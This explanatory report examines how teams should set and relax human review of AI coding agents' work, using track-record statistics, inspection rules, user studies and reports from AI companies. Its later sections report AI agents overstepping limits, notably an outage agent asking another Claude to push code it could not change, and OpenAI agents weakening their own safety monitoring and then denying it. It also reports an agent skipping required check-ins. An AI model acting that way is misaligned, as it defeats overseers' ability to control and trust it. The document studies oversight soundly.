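Review frequency should depend on an agent's past work as well as the risk label on its current change, so Meta's RADAR checks a runbook's last 60 days before approving anything from that runbook. An agent that has written hundreds of correct file writers needs less checking on the next one than an agent new to the job. How much less depends on how many artifacts people have reviewed and how likely they were to notice faults.

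### Updating the estimate of the fault rate

A Beta-Bernoulli update is a standard way to learn from such a record. Each reviewed artifact is either sound or faulty, and a Beta distribution describes how uncertain the team is about the fault rate. In practice the team only has to keep two counts. It starts with a faulty artifacts and b sound ones, which stand for what it believed beforehand, and adds each new result. After n reviews that find f faults, the estimated fault rate is

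(a + f)/(a + b + n)

Suppose the team's starting belief carries as much weight as 100 checked artifacts, three of them faulty. The last column gives the best interval between checks under the square-root rule, using the same costs as earlier.

| Reviews so far | Estimated fault rate | Best interval (artifacts) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 11.5 |
| 40, no faults | 2.1% | 13.7 |
| 200, no faults | 1% | 20 |
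| 200, one fault | 1.3% | 17.3 |
| 200, six faults | 3% | 11.5 |

One clean build of 40 artifacts barely changes the schedule, and even 200 clean reviews don't quite double the interval.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting counts. A team that begins with 0.3 faulty artifacts and 9.7 sound ones also starts at 3%, but its estimate falls to 0.6% after one clean build of 40 artifacts. That is a large drop for so few artifacts, so a team should start with small counts only if it has little reason to believe its original figure.

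The formula also gives the same estimate whatever the order of events. If 200 clean reviews come first and then five of the next ten artifacts are faulty, the estimate is 2.6%, lower than at the start, even though something has clearly gone wrong with the agent or its instructions. A team therefore needs to look at recent work separately.

### What a clean record can support

An estimate is a best guess. Before a team stops reviewing payroll code, it will want to know how bad the fault rate could plausibly be. If the rate is q, the chance that n artifacts are all sound is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%, because a higher rate would make such a clean record unlikely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to

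3/n

After 40 clean reviews, the fault rate could still be about 7%, and after 300 it could still be 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean reviews, or 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. If one review finds a fault, the number needed rises to about 4,700.

The bound assumes that reviewers find every fault. If they catch only a share d of faults, the chance that they find none is (1 − dq)^n, and the limit becomes 3/(dn).

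| Share of faults caught | Upper limit after 3,000 reviews that find nothing | Reviews needed to claim at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 6,000 |
| 13.6% | 0.7% | 22,000 |

The last row again uses the testers' detection rate for dangerous commands. If reviewers stop reading, d is zero and a clean record of any length supports no conclusion. This is a problem because a long clean record might persuade them to stop.

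Less accurate reviewers also make it harder to justify reducing review. When Chatrath and colleagues repeated their calculations with reviewers who were right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the average share of cases that people had to review rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. Most of the tested policies sent every case to a person.

Only reviewed artifacts count towards n, so evidence accumulates more slowly once a team reviews a smaller share of the work. A team that audits a tenth of its agent's work needs 30,000 artifacts to add 3,000 reviews to the record.

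### When a record stops applying

A team that finishes one 40-artifact build a week and reviews every artifact would need 75 weeks to review 3,000. By then the team would almost certainly be using a different model and would have to decide how much of the old record applies to it.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) study how to reuse a self-driving car's safety record after driving conditions change in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. They argue that engineers too often reuse all of the old evidence or throw all of it away. In their example, a car has driven safely through the winter, and they ask how far that record supports a claim about summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confidence for each season that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 10,000. Many prior beliefs fit those assumptions, so they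 use the one that gives the most cautious answer.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, there is 84.4% confidence that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, roughly the same increase as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would give. Further failure-free winter scenarios add less and less confidence.

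As a rough illustration, a software team that started from three faulty artifacts in 100 and has since reviewed 1,000 clean ones would estimate a fault rate of 0.27%, and its best review interval would be about 38 artifacts. If the work changes and the team counts those 1,000 clean artifacts as only 120, the estimate rises to 1.4% and the interval shrinks to 17.

The ratio of 120 to 1,000 applies only to that example, in which the car stayed the same and only the season changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. They also had a reason to think the new conditions were no worse, since dangerous scenarios were rarer in summer, whereas a team whose agent moves on to harder work has no such reason.

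Several changes should make a team discount its record:

- A new model may make fewer mistakes overall but different ones. It may also ask for help more or less often, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests showed.
- A new tool creates new ways to fail. An agent that has never been able to send email has no record of sending it safely.
- A new kind of task needs its own record, since 500 correct button labels are little evidence about tax calculations.
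- Longer runs give errors more chances to compound, so a good record on ten-step runs is weak evidence about 100-step ones.
- Higher stakes leave the fault rate alone but lower the rate a team can accept. If a fault costs 1,000 times as much as a review, that rate is 0.1%, and 100 clean artifacts are nowhere near enough.

### Rules for relaxing and tightening

Buyers of manufactured goods have long had to decide how much to inspect as a supplier's track record builds. MIL-STD-105E, a US military standard for inspecting goods in batches, has normal, reduced and tightened inspection. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*, ten accepted batches in a row allow reduced inspection, and a single rejected batch ends it. Two rejections in five batches trigger tightened inspection, which lasts until five batches in a row are accepted. If five batches in a row remain on tightened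 inspection, inspection stops. *MIL-STD-1916*, another military standard, also requires the supplier to correct the cause before normal inspection resumes. Cook (2022) points out in *Military Standard 105* that such procedures adapt to experience under explicit rules.

In the running example, a team could adapt these rules so that a phase fails if reviewers find two or more faults among its ten artifacts.

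| Current arrangement | Change to | When |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-end review | Failure-only escalation with an audit sample | Ten phases in a row have no faults, reviewers catch most planted faults, and a person approves the change |
| Failure-only escalation with an audit sample | Phase-end review | An audit or a user finds one serious silent fault, or the model, tools or kind of task changes |
| Phase-end review | Per-artifact review | Two of the last five phases fail |
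| Per-artifact review | Phase-end review | The team has fixed the cause, and five phases in a row pass |
| Per-artifact review | No agent on this work | Ten phases go by without meeting that condition |

Nobody has tested these numbers on coding agents, but a team can calculate their likely effects. If reviewers catch every fault, an agent with a 3% fault rate has about a 5% chance of getting through ten phases without a detected fault. If reviewers miss half the faults, that chance rises to 22%, so the rule would often relax review for an agent that had only been lucky.

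The definition of a failed phase also matters. With perfect reviewers, an agent with the usual 3% fault rate has about a 1% chance of failing two phases in five, while an agent with a 10% rate has about a 40% chance. If a single fault were enough to fail a phase, the 3% agent would trigger the rule 39% of the time, and the team would keep tightening review unnecessarily.

Teams should increase review frequency faster than they reduce it, partly because a fault is much stronger evidence about an agent's fault rate than a clean artifact is. Suppose a team wants to know whether its agent's fault rate is 0.1% or 3%. A fault is 30 times as likely at the higher rate, while a clean artifact is only 1.03 times as likely at the lower rate, so it takes about 115 clean artifacts to offset the evidence from one fault.

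Too much review wastes hours that the team can count, but too little does harm that is harder to see, because undetected faults spread into later work. Light review also delays the discovery of problems. If an agent's fault rate jumps to 10% and reviewers catch half of the faults in the work they read, they will find the first one after about 20 artifacts when they read everything, but only after about 200 when they audit a tenth.

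Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose rules with the same imbalance. The agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. It first observes, then produces drafts that a person reviews in full, then does work that a person must approve before it has outside effects, and finally works alone under monitoring. Every promotion after the first requires a rate of human corrections that is both low and lower than it was three review periods earlier, as well as a recorded human decision. If the team has a reliable quality score, that must pass too. Demotion is automatic when corrections become too common or the work looks too unfamiliar. The trigger is a rate so that one bad output doesn't move the agent back and forth between levels.

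Taken literally, the second condition prevents an agent that needed no corrections three periods ago from moving up, because it cannot improve on that record. A team would do better to require only that corrections haven't increased. Weber and Taneja, who work for a company called Pheo, tested their system's quality scoring on a small set of prompts, but didn't test whether the promotion rules move agents up at the right time.

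*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) likewise lets anyone withdraw autonomy without authorization, requires a person to authorize each increase, and never lets the agent set its own level. It also uses time saved by lighter review for continued sampling, so the checks don't compete with other work. A team can limit the damage from early mistakes by starting with work that is easy to undo. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for self-driving cars called confidence bootstrapping, in which early stages restrict the risk while safe driving builds evidence for later stages.

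### What users do as they gain experience

Most people who use agents follow no written rule, and they tend to relax anyway. In the study of Claude Code that it published in February 2026, Anthropic compared users by the number of sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

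Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor agents actively, supervising them differently but no less than new users do. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting.

That is plausible, but the interruption figures don't establish it. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but with prompts turned off they have to interrupt it, so interruptions would rise even if attention stayed the same. Turns may also last longer without prompts. If they lasted twice as long, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than interrupting 5% of the shorter turns. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. For example, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, though the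 most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

Selection could explain much of the pattern. The approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that much probably differ from those who try it a few times and leave. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings pushed new users towards manual approval. Some of the rise may therefore come from people finding the setting they already wanted.

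Later data from Anthropic gives some support to the idea that knowledgeable users have good reason to delegate more. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. Each prompt from a novice set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Novice sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher, after adjusting for the type and value of the task. But a model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, and expertise here means knowing the subject of the task, which a person can fail to learn even over 750 sessions.

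There is also evidence that people review less out of habit, or at least fatigue. By June 2026, Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. People may do this because they trust the agent or are tired of being asked.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation among 400 people reviewing finished code from agents. Each person reviewed at least ten agent pull requests during the first seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't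 becoming more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely reason reviewers approved more and commented less is habit under a growing workload. They reason that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely, and that fewer comments suggest less inspection. This argument is weakened by the fact that reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better. All four main agents received updates in 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They recognise that rising approval would be reasonable if the agents had improved.

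The data so far shows that people supervise agents less closely as they gain experience, but not whether they are right to. Teams could find out by planting faults in the agents' work. If experienced users catch as many as new users do, their lighter supervision is working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known-bad outputs to the approval queue for this purpose. This matters because, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) explains, if people approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states.

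### Hedwig, an agent that learns when to ask

A team could also let software adjust the number of check-ins for each person. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) began with a survey of 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years' experience. A bare majority of 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. The sample is small, but the preference for milestone check-ins fits with the 48-person experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which most participants preferred intermediate checks to a single one at the end.

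Hedwig is a coding agent that runs from the command line. When it proposes an action, the software first applies hard rules, such as never writing to the folder that holds live settings. A small statistical model then scores the action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how many similar actions the developer has approved or refused, whether it affects security, and how confident the agent is. In the published example, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also go ahead, but Hedwig flags them for the developer to inspect afterwards. If an action scores below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks the developer first.

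Each decision the developer makes updates the scoring for that project. If the developer refuses three changes to a file that other programs depend on, they get more questions about similar changes, while five approvals on a minor file lead to fewer. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area without resetting the rest. The agent has no access to the scores or the weights behind them, which should make the scores harder to game.

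The evaluation used two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, and two small tasks with 11 changes in total. Shukla and colleagues gave Hedwig a made-up history of each developer's decisions and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. Another model then judged which changes called for a check-in.

| | Needed check-ins made, cautious developer | Needless check-ins, cautious developer | Needless check-ins, permissive developer |
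|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Code with written instructions | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Code failed to ask about two changes, although its instructions explicitly required it to. Hedwig caught both, but it also kept interrupting a developer who, according to the judge, needed no check-ins. These results come from a single run with no human participants, so they show that the mechanism can work but provide little evidence of how well it would serve real developers.

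A more basic problem is that Hedwig learns mainly from people's approvals, which don't reliably show that the work is correct. In the evaluation, Hedwig treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a typical user who approves without reading would probably meet that threshold. Hedwig also records test failures and how carefully people review, which may reduce the problem. But a team that adopts a similar system should also give it the faults that audits find, so that careless approvals don't lead the agent to check in less often.

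### Agents that check less as they go

An agent's working habits can change too. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) reports a cohort study of 106 agents built on nine models. A cohort study, a method from medical research, follows a group over time and records what its members do without assigning the behaviour. Each agent worked through the same 20 data-analysis tasks in the same order and kept a notebook from one task to the next.

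In 83% of the first ten tasks, agents examined the data before deciding how to analyse it, for example by checking that body-mass figures used valid units. They did this in 68% of the last ten. The share of wrong or missing answers barely changed, from 31% to 29%.

A team that looked only at results would have seen a steady or slightly improving record while the agents became less careful. Yet in the same study, agents that had checked more often on earlier tasks were less likely to get the next one wrong. Their odds of an error were about 18% lower for each standard deviation of extra checking (95% confidence interval, 2% to 33% lower).

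Jiang and Colditz measured agents' checking before the answer it was meant to predict, and adjusted for the model and the task. This rules out some explanations, such as a wrong answer causing the change in checking, but it doesn't show that more checking would make agents more accurate. Agents that check more may also be better in other ways. If the link is causal, Jiang and Colditz estimate that having every agent check as often as the top quarter would eliminate about 7% of wrong or missing answers, with an interval from zero to 14%.

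The fall from 83% to 68% also has more than one possible explanation. Every agent did the tasks in the same order, so the later tasks may have given them less reason to check. Shuffling the order would separate the effect of experience from the effect of the tasks. To find out whether checking helps, researchers could require it of a random subset of agents and compare their answers with the others'.

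In the same study, when two agents built on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. If mistakes were independent and occurred at the overall rate of 30%, this would happen in about 42% of pairs. Agents on the same model therefore tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so 3,000 clean artifacts of much the same kind are weaker evidence than the 3/n bound implies. A team building a track record should include varied and difficult work in it, and should log whether the agent still checks its inputs.

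## Review when an AI system builds its own tools and successors

An AI agent's track record is only as reliable as the checks used to establish it, and AI agents now build many of those checks. An agent may write the tests that screen other agents' code, the instructions for an automated reviewer, the data used to train the next model, or the evaluation used to decide whether that model is ready for release. In self-building work like this, an AI system produces things that people use to make or check that system or its successors.

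Unlike a fault in a button label, a fault in a test can let other faults through, and a fault in training data can change how a later model behaves. If the invoice agent's code and its mistaken test both end up in the training data, a later model could learn to round the tax on each item. Correcting the original file wouldn't change that model.

### Faults in the tools that check other work

Suppose a test generator (a program that writes and runs tests) screens 1,000 artifacts, 3% of which contain a fault. It normally catches 80% of these faults, but a fault in the generator could cut that to 60%.

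| | Working generator | Weakened generator |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty artifacts | 30 | 30 |
| Faults caught | 24 | 18 |
| Silent faults | 6 | 12 |

If the generator has a 3% chance of that fault, its expected extra harm is 0.03 × 6 = 0.18 silent faults. An ordinary artifact also has a 3% chance of a fault, and the generator has a 20% chance of missing it, so the artifact's expected harm is 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 silent faults. The generator's expected extra harm is therefore 30 times as large.

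If a reviewer is equally good at finding faults in the generator and in ordinary artifacts, one 20-minute review of the generator prevents as much harm as ten hours spent reviewing 30 ordinary artifacts. A team short of time should therefore review the generator first, and would be justified in spending much longer than 20 minutes on it.

The ratio grows with the number of artifacts that the generator screens. It is about one at 33 artifacts, so a throwaway test script needs no special care, but it reaches 300 at 10,000. The calculation also assumes that nothing else checks the generator. If another check caught 80% of such faults in the generator, the ratio at 1,000 artifacts would fall from 30 to six.

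With a weakened generator, the team also sees 18 faults instead of 24 and may conclude that the agents are making fewer mistakes. If the team then used the lower fault rate in the square-root rule, it would wait about 15% longer between its own checks when it should be checking more often.

Planted faults can reveal a weakened generator. If a team plants 50 faults, a working generator catches 40 on average and a weakened one catches 30. A team that investigates whenever the generator catches fewer than 35 would notice a weakened one about 90% of the time and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time when the generator is working. Someone other than the agent that built the generator should choose the faults and keep them hidden from that agent.

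After repairing the tool, the team also has to recheck whatever relied on it. Faults can spread the same way in mathematics. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model on October 6 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A proof states which earlier results it uses, which helps people trace the affected work, but few teams record which version of a test generator approved each change. Without that record, they would have to screen everything again.

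### Mistakes that author and checker share

A checker can work as designed and still miss a fault because it makes the same mistake as the author. If one copy of a model wrongly rounds the tax on each item, another copy may see that the code and the test agree and approve both.

Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this. Suppose half of all faults are slips, and a reviewer catches 80% of those. The other half come from misunderstandings that the reviewer shares with the author, so the reviewer catches none of them. One reviewer then finds 40% of all faults. A second reviewer who has the same misunderstandings, but misses slips independently of the first, raises the total to 48%. Adding more such reviewers can't raise it above 50%.

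*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes how shared mistakes could build up over time. The June 2026 hazard analysis covers a composite laboratory, which the researchers assembled from laws, research and AI companies' public documents. They don't claim that any real developer works exactly this way.

The term "codebase saturation" describes a process in which an agent reads the existing code before each new task, and its own merged changes become part of what it reads. After some months, the tests, documentation and examples of normal code largely reflect the agent's judgment. If the agent has a consistent bias, the tests that should expose it may contain the same bias.

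People can adopt an agent's mistakes too. A reviewer usually receives the agent's explanation along with the code, and reading it first shapes what they expect the code to do. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time may confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging what the code does. Reviewers can reduce this risk by using the original request to write down what the change should do before they read the agent's explanation.

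Anthropic tries to limit shared mistakes by using several AI reviewers, each with its own narrow job. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that one reason is that they "do not share biases and blindspots". Separate instructions and context should help when a mistake comes from one agent misreading a conversation. They may not help when it comes from training, because Claude is both the main author and the main reviewer at Anthropic, and Jiang and Colditz found that agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same tasks.

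Clinton gives no figures on how often the reviewers miss the same fault, but a team can measure this by planting faults. If each of two reviewers misses 20% of the planted faults and their mistakes are independent, about 4% of the faults should get past both. If 15% get past both, the second reviewer adds little.

### How Anthropic reviews code that Claude writes

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it reviews the work its AI systems do on their own tools and successors. Claude writes about 80% of the code that the company merges, according to Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer. Cat Wu, who works on the company's coding agent, said in an interview that an internal version of Claude Tag, which takes requests from staff in the messaging app Slack, lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and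 Thariq from the Claude Code team*).

How much human review a change gets depends on which part of the code it touches. An automated reviewer examines every pull request. For the core of Claude Code, a person who owns that code must also approve each change. The system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every session, has an owner too. For what Wu calls the "outer layers" of the product, Claude's review can be enough. This fits the test generator example, since a few words in the system prompt can affect every session.

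The team took more than six months to reach this arrangement. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then identified files where automated review was "catching 100% of the issues" and stopped requiring human review for them. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a test set, and later versions of the automated reviewer must not do worse on that set. New models also have to pass the team's evaluations before they replace old ones.

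The 100% figure covers only issues that somebody found. A fault that both human reviewers and Claude missed wouldn't appear in the comparison, and it would enter the test set only if it later caused an incident that someone traced. Once people stop reading those files, the team also loses its main source of new comparisons.

Clinton describes several safeguards that partly make up for this. People review a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards risky changes. New AI reviewers start in "shadow mode", where a person must approve their comments, and staff test them by submitting malicious changes. In some codebases, every change still requires human approval.

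Clinton also reports that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. All of those bugs got past whatever review existed at the time, so the result is good evidence for adding automated review. It is weaker evidence for removing human reviewers, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught but the automated checks would have missed.

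Clinton doesn't say whether changes to a trusted AI reviewer go through the same trial as a new one. They probably should, since one bad change can affect every pull request the reviewer reads. When an agent discovers a new type of bug, Anthropic updates the relevant instruction file that tells Claude how to write secure code, to prevent that bug in future. An error in that update could also affect a lot of later code.

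One of Clinton's examples shows how a model upgrade can undermine an old safeguard. Anthropic had an agent that investigated outages. It could read logs, write documents and post messages, but couldn't change code. After an upgrade, the agent asked another Claude over Slack to push a fix. A required human review caught the attempt. Clinton concludes that a team should limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, rather than rely on its instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do. An upgrade is also a reason to reset the agent's track record.

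### Why longer runs leave more work unchecked

Teams often tie human checks to events, such as starting a task or merging its result. In Carlucci and colleagues' composite laboratory, people check at set points in a task, so the agent takes more actions between checks as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent takes six actions a minute and a person reviews only the finished work. The agent then takes 60 actions before review in a ten-minute task and 2,880 in an eight-hour task, so the review of the longer task has to cover 48 times as many actions. A team that gives its agents longer tasks can therefore greatly reduce its oversight without anyone deciding to, even if it still reviews every task once.

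Monitoring closes only part of this gap. The composite laboratory has an AI monitor that reads sessions after they finish, and a flagged case takes about 30 minutes to reach a person. By then somebody may already have merged the code. Software filters out most of the cases the monitor flags, and people read only tens a week.

Carlucci and colleagues propose that when agents work faster than people can detect and stop a problem, the system should slow them down or hold their output until the checks catch up. They apply this to actions that affect safety, which limits the delay. For example, an agent could write a draft at full speed, while any change to a monitoring tool waits for a person to review it.

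They also describe how several safeguards can weaken at once. A company grants exceptions to its permission rules, removes alarms that have never found anything, and leaves its review rules unchanged as pull requests increase. Each decision may be sensible, but all respond to the same pressure to work faster, and together they can let one fault pass every check. Relaxing such controls may also be easier than tightening them. In the public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that can allow early internal use of a model but none that can restrict its use later, though they note that companies may have one they haven't disclosed.

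The analysis identifies ways oversight could fail but doesn't estimate how often it does. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and deliberately didn't rank the hazards. Their account of gradual weakening also assumes that agents aren't trying to evade the checks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one later denied it, so that assumption may not hold.

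### Different tasks, different success rates

A laboratory that used one review frequency for all its research would check some work too much and other work too little. For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, the company estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

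| Task | Period | Success without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Watching training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | October | 46% (23% in March) |
| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | October | 35% (13% in March) |
| Writing code that runs finished models and serves them to users | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

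The earlier rule for when a review is worth its cost gives a rough sense of the difference. If every failure would go unnoticed without a review, and reviewers caught all of them, reviewing the serving code would be worthwhile once a failure cost 1.3 times as much as the review. For watching training runs, a failure would have to cost 4.8 times as much as the review.

Many failures are obvious, however, and an agent that gives up on a task does less harm than one that returns plausible but wrong code. The success rates don't separate these two kinds of failure, so a laboratory that wants to set review frequency by task type should record how many failures in each task type were hard to notice.

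Success rates also don't measure the consequences of failure. Agents are much better at watching training runs than at writing serving code, but a laboratory might still want a person to look at training runs more often. Watching a run is a form of checking, so a problem the agent misses could spoil the model that the run produces.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. If agents failed at a steady rate per hour, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply about 21% on six-hour tasks. OpenAI estimated 35%, so researchers may be choosing the long tasks more carefully. A team that relaxed review because of the average, and then gave agents a wider range of long tasks, could see more failures than it expected.

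Agents also produce far too much work for people to review all of it closely. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent eight hours only on review would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work.

### Whether AI can take over phase reviews

Letting AI conduct the phase-end reviews is one way to free up people's time. In research, the first such review often comes before any code exists, when someone decides which proposal to pursue. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals, argue that without a reliable check at this point, autonomous agents risk repeating flawed methods on a larger scale.

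*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make such judgments about AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Doing well on those tests therefore doesn't seem to make a model good at judging proposals.

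With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each proposal answers it. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

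The human figure needs some caution too, because it measures whether the researchers agreed, not whether they were right. Before discussion, and without the filters, estimated agreement was only 53%. Discussion and a filter for confidence raised it to 68%, and requiring a clear difference in scores accounts for much of the remaining increase. People are therefore also unreliable on close calls. If a team keeps people in charge of this review, two of them should judge separately and then discuss their disagreements.

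AI does much better when an experiment can settle the question. In *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark from P-Zero Research, a model designs a series of experiments on a fixed research problem while a separate agent writes the code. On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37), at about one thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt.

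Together, the two benchmarks suggest letting agents design experiments before letting them choose what to study. An agent could decide which settings to try next if everyone accepts the measure of success. A person should still decide whether that measure captures what the team cares about, because TASTE suggests that models can't yet settle that kind of question.

### How much people should stay involved

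People who work on these systems disagree about how human review should change as models improve. Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, argues in *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) that the balance between trusting and checking should keep shifting, because work that needs a person today may not need one with the next model. Fung still wants experts to review legal risk and security-sensitive code. Wu told Willison that the team is trying to reach a point where people "don't need to be in the loop".

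The best evidence for this view is that people review poorly. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, a classifier did far better than people, so requiring a person's approval doesn't necessarily make work safer. But a team that relaxes review as models improve needs a trustworthy way to measure that improvement. If the models help build their own evaluations, a weakened evaluation can make the next model look better and give the team a reason to review even less.

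That is the main argument for keeping people involved in the decisions that shape later checks. Carlucci and colleagues go further and recommend that companies create and maintain evaluation criteria, monitoring tools and training data independently of the system being evaluated. That would be very hard for a company whose model writes most of its code. The company could more easily let agents draft an evaluation while people decide what it should measure, supply some of the expected answers and approve every change.

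This approach requires a team to know which decisions affect later checks. A change to a shared test library may look like routine cleanup, so the team should keep a list of the files its checks depend on and require approval for any change to them. People also have to be able to judge what they approve. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* raises the possibility that models will write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand, which would make it very hard to tell whether the models are acting as intended.

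If that happens, the remaining option is to slow the work to a pace that people can follow. For example, a team could refuse to merge any change to its checking tools that nobody on the team can explain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called more broadly for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

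Companies would lose a lot by slowing down. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff to keep three months of access to the best agents. A company that slows down alone loses that advantage to its competitors, so rules that bind everyone would make slowing down easier.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human oversight requires attention, knowledge of what the agent is doing, and skill in the work itself, and that long use of automation erodes all three. They say current products make this worse because designers build them around the agent's process and leave users to follow a fast, dense stream of actions.

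They also warn that poor oversight can create a feedback loop, because companies commonly train models on human feedback. If people approve an agent's work without reading it and a company trains on those approvals, the next model may learn that such work is acceptable. Even routine approvals, such as those for a button's code, would then be part of how an AI system builds its successor.

Someone could accept most of this and still argue for lighter review. If constant checking wears people out, a company should ask them to check less and let software handle the rest. Clinton makes the related point that security bugs regularly get past human code review, even though it has long been the standard. But people who review less often also get less practice, as do people who review only after an alarm.

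It is uncertain which effect matters more. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research in many fields and on developers' own accounts, and describe some of the evidence about AI as early.

They recommend deliberate pauses at important points, displays that help people regain their understanding of the work, training in recognising fatigue, job rotation, and regular practice of the underlying skills. These remedies don't require a person to approve everything, and they fit well with keeping people involved in the decisions that shape later checks.

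### Assessment by outsiders

Routine reviewers decide whether a particular artifact can go ahead, while outside assessors, who didn't build the system, periodically check whether the whole arrangement still works. The assessors are less likely to share the team's assumptions or feel pressure from its deadlines, but they see much less of the daily work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic on November 5, 2026. According to The Rundown AI's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. At that pace, the models would make what used to be a year's progress in a little over six months, so a review policy that a company revisits once a year could fall well behind.

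METR measured the pace of progress, not the quality of Anthropic's code review. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment. Anthropic also removed from the public version much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

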